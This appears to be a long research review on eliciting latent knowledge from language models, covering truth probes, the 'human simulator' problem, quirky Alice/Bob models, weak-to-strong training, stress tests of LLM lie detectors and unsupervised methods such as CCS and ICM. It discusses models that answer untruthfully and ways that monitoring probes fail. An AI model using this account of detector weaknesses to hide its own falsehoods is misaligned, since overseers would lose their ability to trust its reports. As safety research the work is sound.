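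Some hard questions are merely difficult, meaning people know they can't answer them, and others are deceptive, meaning people are confident in a wrong answer. Whether a given 40-digit number is prime is a difficult question for most people. Whether the diamond is in the SmartVault becomes a deceptive question if a good photograph covers the camera lens, because people who see the footage will all confidently give the same wrong answer. If labellers skip questions they feel unsure about, they remove the difficult ones from the training set but leave in any deceptive ones.

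The table shows the AUROC that three ideal probes would get if the model knew every answer, labellers guessed on difficult questions, experts got those questions right, and everyone, including experts, got deceptive questions wrong.

| The probe follows | Easy | Difficult | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the labellers would conclude | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| What experts would conclude | 1 | 1 | 0 |

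A high score on difficult questions rules out a probe that imitates the labellers, but not one that imitates experts, whose conclusions a language model may well represent. Testing for every kind of human simulator requires deceptive questions, because only they separate what the model itself represents as true from what any such simulator would report.

In a dataset of yes/no questions, the deceptive questions are the ones most people get wrong. Accuracy near 50 percent indicates that a question is hard, while accuracy well below that indicates that something is misleading people.

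The table assumes that the model knows every answer, which will often be false for difficult questions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out that a probe with only two outputs must label a statement true or false even when the model doesn't know which it is. A low score on difficult questions may therefore mean only that the model had no answer to elicit.

### Alice and Bob

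Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for studying both changes together. They fine-tuned each model on one task to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. Eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and 12 tasks gave 96 quirky models. Four of the tasks show how the researchers defined Bob's errors and the difficulty of a question.

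| Task | Bob says yes if | A question is easier if |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sum | the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | the smaller number is small |
| Is this city its region's capital? | it is the region's most populous city | the city is large |
| Did this author write this book? | the author's first name is right | the book has many ratings on Goodreads |
| Is this review positive? | it contains any of 2,000 positive words | other language models predict the right answer confidently |

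For "23 + 45 = 78", Alice answers "false" and Bob answers "true". Mallen and colleagues called the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. In the most demanding experiment, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, so the questions got harder and the model's answers became untruthful between training and testing.

They measured success by how much of a performance gap each probe recovered:

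$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. Both probes are scored against the correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the probe is no better than one that learned Bob's errors, and a PGR of 1 means it works as well as if the model had been answering truthfully.

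Besides logistic regression, they tried a "difference in means" probe, whose weights are the average activation for true examples minus the average for false ones. They also tried giving probes a contrast pair, the activations for the same question followed by each of the two possible answers. The table gives the percentage of the gap each probe recovered, averaged over models and tasks.

| Probe | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
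|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 |
| Difference in means | 76 | 69 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 89 | 75 |
| Difference in means, contrast pairs | 85 | 72 |

In the hardest test, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The averages hide some variation between tasks. On the capitals and authors tasks, the models barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor and ceiling are nearly equal and the percentages for those tasks mean little.

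In the middle layers, probes usually kept following the truth when the name changed to Bob, but in later layers some followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe got at least 95 percent of its best above-chance score on questions like those in training, a rule that needs no labels from Bob's contexts. The truth was still readable at the end of the network, where a probe trained on correct labels from Bob's contexts had an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The late probes that failed had picked up the wrong signal, as had the probes Jayabahu trained on ally trials.

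Difference-in-means probes did better than ordinary linear classifiers when only the difficulty of the questions changed. Mallen and colleagues reversed the activations along each probe's direction and found that the difference-in-means direction had much more effect on the model's answers than the logistic regression one. They suggest this may explain the method's robustness, since features that cause an output may be more stable under new conditions than features that only correlate with it.

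They also fitted an anomaly detector to the scores that probes at every layer gave on Alice's easy questions, using no examples of Bob. With probes trained by logistic regression on contrast pairs, the detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector could warn people that the model is no longer answering in the way they checked, though it would not give them the right answer.

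### What Bob doesn't test

The hard questions in these experiments are difficult but not misleading. For example, adding two four-digit numbers takes longer than adding two single-digit numbers, but it doesn't lead people to one particular wrong answer.

Bob's errors follow a rule, so they resemble a labeller's systematic mistakes more closely. But Alice's training questions include cases like "23 + 45 = 78" with the correct label "false", so a probe that had learned Bob's rule would have scored badly in training. The SmartVault equivalent would be training data that includes some undetectable thefts labelled "stolen". Alice's labels leave open only whether the probe follows the truth or the model's next answer, as Mallen and colleagues acknowledge. A closer test of the human simulator would train the probe only on questions where Alice and Bob agree, then score it on questions where they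 differ.

The name in the prompt also marks exactly when the model's behaviour changes. Mallen and colleagues describe a worse case that they didn't test, in which a model never answers by tracking the truth. People can't tell, because its method gives wrong answers only on questions they can't check. A model that always says what people will accept would be an example. A probe trained on its checkable answers would have no examples of the model answering by tracking the truth.

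### From school science to college science

Do models get hard questions right after training on easy ones, when nothing makes them answer untruthfully? Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied this with questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. They compared three versions of a model on the same hard test questions: one that had seen only easy examples, one that had seen hard examples, and one that had seen none. Their measure is

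$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{None}}{\text{Hard} - \text{None}}$$

where each term is an accuracy on the hard questions. If a model gets 50 percent without examples, 58 percent after easy ones and 60 percent after hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80 percent of the benefit.

With Llama-2-70B and about ten examples in the prompt, the figure was between 70 and 100 percent on all six human measures of hardness, which included school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. High-school examples worked as well as college ones for college science questions. Linear probes trained on 160 examples also generalised well. The benefit shrank when the gap in difficulty was very large. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent and third-grade examples 57 percent.

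Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones when the hard ones are more likely to have wrong labels. Hase and colleagues trained probes on data in which hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong, probes trained on easy questions did better on hard questions than probes trained on hard ones.

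The questions are all difficult, but people had already labelled them reliably, which Hase and colleagues needed in order to score the answers. They warn that the results may not extend to cases such as unsolved scientific problems. On the college chemistry questions, a probe that followed what a chemistry lecturer would say would do just as well as one that followed the model's own account. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining. Some exam questions surely mislead students, but none of the hardness measures records whether people who get a question wrong tend to choose the same wrong answer.

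Easy training data doesn't always work this well. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models on chess puzzles from a website that rates each puzzle by how well people do on it. Training only on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300 improved accuracy on the full test set, but left accuracy on puzzles rated 2,000 or more about the same or slightly lower. Chess engines can find the best moves, so a study that recorded which wrong moves people choose could separate puzzles that mislead people from those that are merely difficult.

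Newer models seem to give probes a more consistent signal. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model. This suggests that some of the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from weaker models rather than from probing itself. But the study counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. Marks and Tegmark's probe for city statements also did worse on negated statements with the larger of two Llama 2 models.

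Bao and colleagues also report that probes trained on simple statements generalise to exam and trivia questions, and they consider this promising for eliciting latent knowledge. Their training labels were correct, and the exam and trivia questions have accepted answers. The results support the hope that one probe can work across many subjects and formats, but they can't show whether the probe would contradict the accepted answer when the model has better information.

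### When the labels come from a weaker model

People can't easily collect a large set of examples that fooled them, because they would have to know the right answers. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small language model in place of the person. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They had the correct answers, so they could score the result by the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the large model is only as accurate as the small one and 1 if it is as accurate as it would be after training on correct labels.

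The large models consistently outperformed the small ones that had labelled their data. On language tasks, a model at the level of GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. Results were mixed on chess puzzles. They were poor on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, where the large models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

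The large models also copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how often the large model agreed with the small one on test examples. Suppose the small model is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions, the large model is right on 76, and they agree on 84. With $S$, $A$ and $G$ for these three rates, the share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer is

$$\frac{G - A + (1 - S)}{2} = \frac{0.84 - 0.76 + 0.30}{2} = 0.19.$$

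In this case, the large model repeats 19 of the small model's 30 mistakes but is still more accurate overall. In the real experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the small model's accuracy, which is possible only if the large model repeats some of the small model's mistakes.

The large model copied more of the labels' mistakes as training went on. When the gap between the two models was large, its accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered gap by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the large model for being confident in its own predictions when they contradict the labels. When the models differed most in size, this raised the median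 recovered gap from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the large model copied fewer mistakes.

Larger models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues are cautious about concluding from this that human simulators will become less of a problem as models improve. Their models had learned from human text and had no particular need to represent the errors of a small language model. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may copy human errors much more easily.

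To test how much this matters, they made the mistakes easier to copy. In one experiment, they replaced the small model with a linear probe that could use only the first $k$ entries of each activation vector. They then trained a second probe on the first probe's labels. The second probe could use every entry, so it could copy the first exactly by giving the extra entries zero weight. It was only slightly more accurate than the first probe, and it agreed with the first probe far more often than the first probe was right. When the researchers instead introduced the same number of mistakes by flipping labels at random, the second probe was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

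They then combined random and systematic mistakes by randomly flipping some of the labels produced by a probe that used 300 entries, and trained a second probe on the result. The second probe's accuracy was close to the 300-entry probe's, so it had averaged out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones. The training-loss calculation predicts this difference between unpredictable and learnable mistakes.

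In a more extreme experiment, every question ended with the small model's opinion, written as a sentence saying that the writer thinks the answer is correct or incorrect. The average recovered gap fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the extra loss term it was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

Weak-to-strong training includes questions that mislead the labeller, since some of the small model's mistakes follow patterns. This makes it a better test of whether a model copies its labeller than the experiments with school and college questions. But unlike the plan of labelling only easy questions, it uses training labels that contain these mistakes, so it rewards copying them. The result with the opinion in the prompt therefore doesn't show that a model would follow that opinion if every training label had been correct.

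Other results suggest that a network can keep its more accurate information after learning from flawed labels. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a network on a small model's labels, then trained probes on correct ones. These probes had an average accuracy of 78 percent, compared with 72 percent for probes on the original network. They also trained linear probes on image networks that had learned without any labels, using training labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 percent. The probe on the best network reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels. A probe can therefore recover knowledge its labeller lacks even when the network has never learned from people's answers.

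### Easy questions, untruthful contexts

The experiments with Alice and Bob suggest that probes in the middle layers often still work when the model switches to untruthful answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much this depends on the training data. The researchers had three language models play 15 characters who deny well-known facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They then tested whether eight linear probes from earlier work, plus a version of one that they adapted to chat, could tell the characters' falsehoods from the ordinary assistant's truthful answers.

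Most of the earlier probes did well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer came with a character's prompt and every true answer with the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers under the character's prompt, which made several probes much worse. They then built three further tests, in each of which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

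- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model considers a false answer more likely.
- **A character's belief:** the prompt states that the character privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

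The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
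| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every probe in the table except the last fails the compliance test. The failing probes had mostly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually coincided with telling the truth in their training data. A character's stated belief misled them much less. This is mildly reassuring about human simulators, although the character in the prompt is not the person who supplied the labels.

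The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data includes questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, but the labels still record what is true. The compliant answer is then false and far more likely, so a probe can't fit these labels by following compliance or likelihood. Jayabahu's probes recovered in the same way once their training data included rival trials. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the perfect scores on the three extra tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confusions. The improvement from 0.885 to 0.976 under the characters' prompts is more informative, since the probe had never seen those characters.

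A probe that passes tests for known confusions may still have others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three extra tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers appeared under the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confusions to find.

Human opinion could be one of them, but their data can't show whether it is. The questions are neither difficult nor deceptive for people today, who know that the Earth goes round the Sun. The researchers also discarded every question on which the ordinary assistant disagreed with the accepted answer, because they wanted to test whether probes could recover knowledge the model had shown it had. On the remaining questions, the model's usual belief always matches the accepted answer, so a probe that follows accepted opinion would score exactly as well as one that follows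 the model's belief.

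## Can a model's knowledge be found without labels?

Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid labellers' mistakes by using no labels. It searches for the model's answers using properties that true answers must have, such as logical consistency, so the training objective doesn't refer to anyone's judgement. In the SmartVault example, nobody would have to say whether the diamond was still there after a theft that fooled the camera. Researchers could also train on the hard questions instead of training on easy ones and hoping the result carries over.

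Without human labels, training no longer rewards a probe for copying people's mistakes. But a search for consistent answers will find the answers that reflect the model's knowledge only if other sets of answers are less consistent or harder to find.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a linear probe as follows:

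1. Take a set of yes/no questions and write each one out with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in each pair is true.
2. Run both texts through the model and save their activations, $\phi(x^+)$ for the "Yes" text and $\phi(x^-)$ for the "No" text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every $\phi(x^+)$ and the average "No" activation from every $\phi(x^-)$.
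4. Train a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ or $p^-$, by minimising the loss below.
5. Answer each question with the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$.

The third step, normalisation, is needed because the texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true. Without it, a probe could detect the word "Yes" instead of truth. Subtracting the averages removes whatever all the "Yes" texts share and keeps what varies from question to question.

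The loss for one question is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only when one of the probabilities is near zero.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
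|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss doesn't determine which answers are true. A probe that gets every question right has a loss of zero, and so does one that gets every question wrong, because swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ doesn't change the loss. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy. This choice uses labels, and it means no probe can score below 50 percent.

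They also describe how to determine the sign without labels. If two statements are in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "both are true" must be false. The group containing this combined statement is therefore the false one, provided that the model can evaluate the combination. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this kind of logic to make the method fully unsupervised.

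CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the average because it had been trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, gave 67.2 percent, and logistic regression on correct labels gave 83.7 percent. Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent across the datasets.

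"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested whether contrast-consistent search (CCS) could find knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. The test put absurd answers at the start of the prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. However, correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the drop may be due to the unfamiliar format rather than to the model imitating false answers. The other models' direct answers changed much less.

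A simpler method did almost as well as CCS. Burns and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the two normalised activations in each pair. This gave an average accuracy of 70.1 percent without the CCS loss, so most of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs.

### Opinions are consistent too

Burns and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to share. Many features do lack these properties. For example, the length of a question is the same for both texts in a pair, so a probe that tracked it would give both texts the same probability and have a high loss.

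Human beliefs also pass this test easily. Someone who thinks the diamond is in the room accepts "Is the diamond in the room? Yes" and rejects the same question with "No". In the earlier SmartVault calculation, the owner was 99.999 percent sure that the diamond was there, while the predictor gave it a 2 percent chance. Both sets of probabilities are perfectly consistent, so only the confidence loss differs. It is $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ for the direct translator and $0.00001^2 = 10^{-10}$ for the human simulator. The human simulator's loss is slightly lower because the owner is more certain than the predictor.

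Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a much more general result. Let $h$ assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way at all. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has the loss

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

So any set of yes/no answers can get a perfect score, including a random one. Their other theorem extends this to imperfect probes: for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. (This uses a version of the loss that treats "Yes" and "No" symmetrically.)

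These theorems show that such probes exist, but the probes might not be linear, or training might not find them. These are serious limitations for a random set of answers, but they offer less reassurance about human opinion, which language models may well represent in a form that a linear probe can read.

More consistency checks would help rule out random answers but not well-reasoned opinions. The SmartVault's human simulator uses a Bayes net, so its probabilities obey every law of probability even when the footage is misleading. Real people contradict themselves, though, and extra checks might penalise a probe that reproduced their contradictions. The method for settling the sign doesn't rule out opinions either. It can also distinguish "people believe this" from "people reject this", because people reject the combination of a statement they accept and one they reject.

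### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what the method finds in practice, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The questions were about whether film reviews were positive or negative. In one experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS, PCA and a clustering method called k-means had all classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy now fell to chance, 50 percent. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did the same, some of them perfectly, although the result depended on their random starting weights.

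A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the prompt stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. With a version of T5, another model, trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

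The toy case from earlier sections helps explain this. Let $e$ be $+1$ for a text that ends in "positive" and $-1$ for one that ends in "negative". Suppose the activations are

$$\phi = e\,(s + \hat z\,u + c\,\hat h\,v),$$

where $s$, $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$ have length one, $\hat z$ is the model's own answer and $\hat h$ is Alice's. If each answer is positive half the time, normalisation removes only $s$. The difference between the two texts in a pair is then

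$$2\,(\hat z\,u + c\,\hat h\,v).$$

When the two answers are unrelated, PCA picks the larger feature, which is Alice's opinion if $c > 1$. When they always agree, it picks $u + cv$, the same direction that gradient descent found from labels. On a question where the answers later differ, this direction again follows Alice if $c > 1$. So in this toy case, the result depends on which feature is larger in the network, with or without labels.

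The toy case assumes that the model represents the product $e\hat h$, which switches sign within each pair. Such a switch is harder to explain in the banana experiment, because both texts in a pair end with the same added word. A reader commenting on Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' discussion of the paper pointed out that a probe for "banana" alone would have a high CCS loss. The reply was that the model also represents the combination of the added word and the answer, and that this combination remains after normalisation. Unpublished plots supported this, but whether models usually represent such combinations remained a matter of speculation.

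For Alice, the product is $+1$ whenever the word in her statement matches the word at the end of the text, so it can be interpreted without reference to opinions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may only detect whether these two words are the same. The experiment shows that unsupervised methods can miss the correct answer, but it is weaker evidence that these methods find representations of what someone believes.

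Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. She disliked capitalism, so she always answered those wrong. On new texts about companies, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes were accurate on other topics, so they had not simply failed. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate even on companies.

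Using an ordinary prompt, with no characters or added words, doesn't avoid the problem either. Farquhar and colleagues got better results from Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by telling it to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths. A method that reliably found the model's knowledge shouldn't need this instruction.

### Could researchers check every candidate?

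Burns replies to the problem of other consistent features that if a model has only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could find them all and then work out which one represents what the model knows. This would need very little outside information. Three yes/no questions can identify one of eight candidates if each question rules out half of those that remain. But to choose between the model's account and human opinion, we would need a question that people get wrong but whose right answer we somehow know.

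Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that there would be only a few candidates. A model trained on internet text may represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. It has room for many such features because their directions can overlap, which lets a network store more features than it has activation entries. A more capable system might also represent agents that aren't human. For example, it might imagine a near-copy of itself that was wrong on one point, to work out what would follow if it were wrong there itself. A probe that tracked the copy's beliefs would look right on almost every other question.

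Farquhar and colleagues have limited evidence that CCS can find the beliefs of other people. They tried to demonstrate this using statements that implied a political position associated with mistaken beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They list several possible reasons, including a bug, a model that was too weak and a wrong hypothesis. Most of them still thought the hypothesis was 90 to 95 percent likely to be true, and one put the likelihood at 75 percent.

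They were more than 95 percent confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for alignment, and about 70 percent confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They would become more optimistic if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the characters it simulates, found a loss with a good theoretical reason to pick out the model's own knowledge, or devised an objective test of whether that knowledge was among the features a method had found.

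A commenter went further and argued that a base model, which has only learned to continue human text, has no knowledge of its own to find. On this view, the nearest thing would be an average of human opinions. However, a model can learn patterns from human text that human readers can't detect, and later work provides an example.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the probe and used the model's own predictions to label a dataset. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels that make sense together. It gives a labelled dataset $D$ the score

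$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

$P$ is the probability the model gives to the label $y_i$ after seeing the example $x_i$ and all the other labelled examples. The sum measures how well the labels predict one another. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

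Suppose one question in the dataset is whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and another is whether writing correct code or cheating on software tests is more harmless. Labels that favour honesty and correct code fit one idea of harmlessness, so each helps the model predict the other. Labels that favour honesty and cheating don't contradict each other logically, but each is a poor guide to the other. ICM also has less trouble with the sign than CCS, because ICM's labels are words such as "True", whose meaning the model has already learned.

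Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and if the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ gets smaller over time. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on test questions, in percent, for versions of Llama 3.1. The CCS figures are for the best layer.

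| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on external labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

These results are impressive, but part of the advantage over CCS may come from training the whole model instead of a linear probe. The external labels were correct answers except in the third row, where each label was a single crowd worker's judgement of a pair of replies. The test answers in that row were majority votes among four people. The model trained on ICM's labels therefore predicted the majority's choice better than the model trained on the workers' labels, but a human simulator would also predict that choice well.

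The blog task is more relevant to latent knowledge. Wen and colleagues took pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, from a collection in which the bloggers had reported their gender. Five annotators were only 60 percent accurate on a test sample, while ICM reached almost 80 percent without any labels, so it clearly hadn't just simulated the annotators. The commenter's suggestion that base models contain only human opinion also looks too strong, since these base models could use information that the human readers couldn't.

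The task is difficult for people, in the sense used earlier, rather than deceptive. People do slightly better than chance and presumably know they are unsure, so no strong human opinion competes with the right answer. The most informative pairs would be those in which stereotypes about men's and women's writing suggest the wrong author, but an average over all pairs doesn't show the results for those pairs separately.

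The score does not rule out labels that reflect a coherent human opinion. Suppose a model can label 1,000 questions according to either what it knows or what an informed person would say. If it gives the correct labels an average probability of 0.90 and the human ones 0.95 (as geometric means), the log-probabilities sum to about $-105$ and $-51$. If neither set contains a contradiction, the search should select the human labels. Human answers might well be easier to predict for a model trained on human text.

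Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. They conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning those that stand out in how it understands the task. This limit seems reasonable for a private taste in poetry, but it would be more worrying if "what is really in the room" were less salient to a model than "what the camera shows".

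Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tried ICM on a commercial scale. They used Claude 4 Sonnet's base model to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels to score replies, and used its scores to train a chat assistant. On average, the assistant did about as well as one based on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. When they announced the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, they reported that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. Another reward model judged the assistants in the Sonnet experiment, so the result shows that ICM can replace a lot of human labelling, but not that it finds answers people would reject.

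### When something else is more salient than truth

Most of these tests used fairly convenient data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, made the data less convenient in three ways and tested unsupervised methods alongside a probe trained on easy questions. The easy questions were statements that one number is larger than another. They did not run ICM, but they included a method that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly labels examples using its own previous labels. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as ICM. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and some used the 70B version.

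Methods for finding a model's knowledge can detect salient features other than truth. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

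Canavan and colleagues also used political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the question in the prompt was about leaning, and almost every method's answers still did when the question was about factual correctness. Similarly, with online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness even when the question was about sexual explicitness. These competing features were already in the data, unlike the professor's answer, and researchers might not notice such features in a new dataset.

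**Training data can be unbalanced.** Someone looking for malicious computer commands, for instance, will mostly have harmless examples. In the toy case, normalising unbalanced data removes much of the truth feature. If 99 percent of the answers are "yes", the average of $\hat z$ is 0.98, and the variance left after subtracting it is $1 - 0.98^2 \approx 0.04$, compared with 1 for balanced data. A balanced distracting feature a fifth as large would vary as much.

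In the experiment, the task was to rank malicious sequences of ten commands above safe ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons didn't use these examples, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did worse than on balanced data when every training solution was correct, as expected, but at least as well when every solution was incorrect. The toy case predicts that both kinds of imbalance should reduce performance equally, so it leaves out something important about how these models represent mistakes.

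**Questions without an answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements that are neither true nor false. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and put the value judgements in between. To measure this, they calculated

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for the maths solutions and $X$ is an equal mixture of the scores for both kinds of statement. If the maths scores are $+1$ and $-1$ equally often and every value judgement gets 0, the result is 100 percent. If the value judgements also get $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, it is 50 percent. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method was below 60 percent, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. For CCS, the confidence loss may be partly responsible, since it penalises a probability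 of 0.5 even when a question has no answer.

Changing the normalisation did not solve the problem of salient features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar pairs of activations and normalising each group separately. If one group contained all the texts in which Alice says "positive", her opinion would be constant within the group and normalisation would remove it. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the maths problems that included a professor's opinion, it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA.

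They had more hope for two other remedies. The first was to train a probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on correct labels for the easy ones. The second was to combine the scores of many random probes or many principal components in an ensemble, in the hope that at least one of them tracks the truth. They weighted each member either by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy questions.

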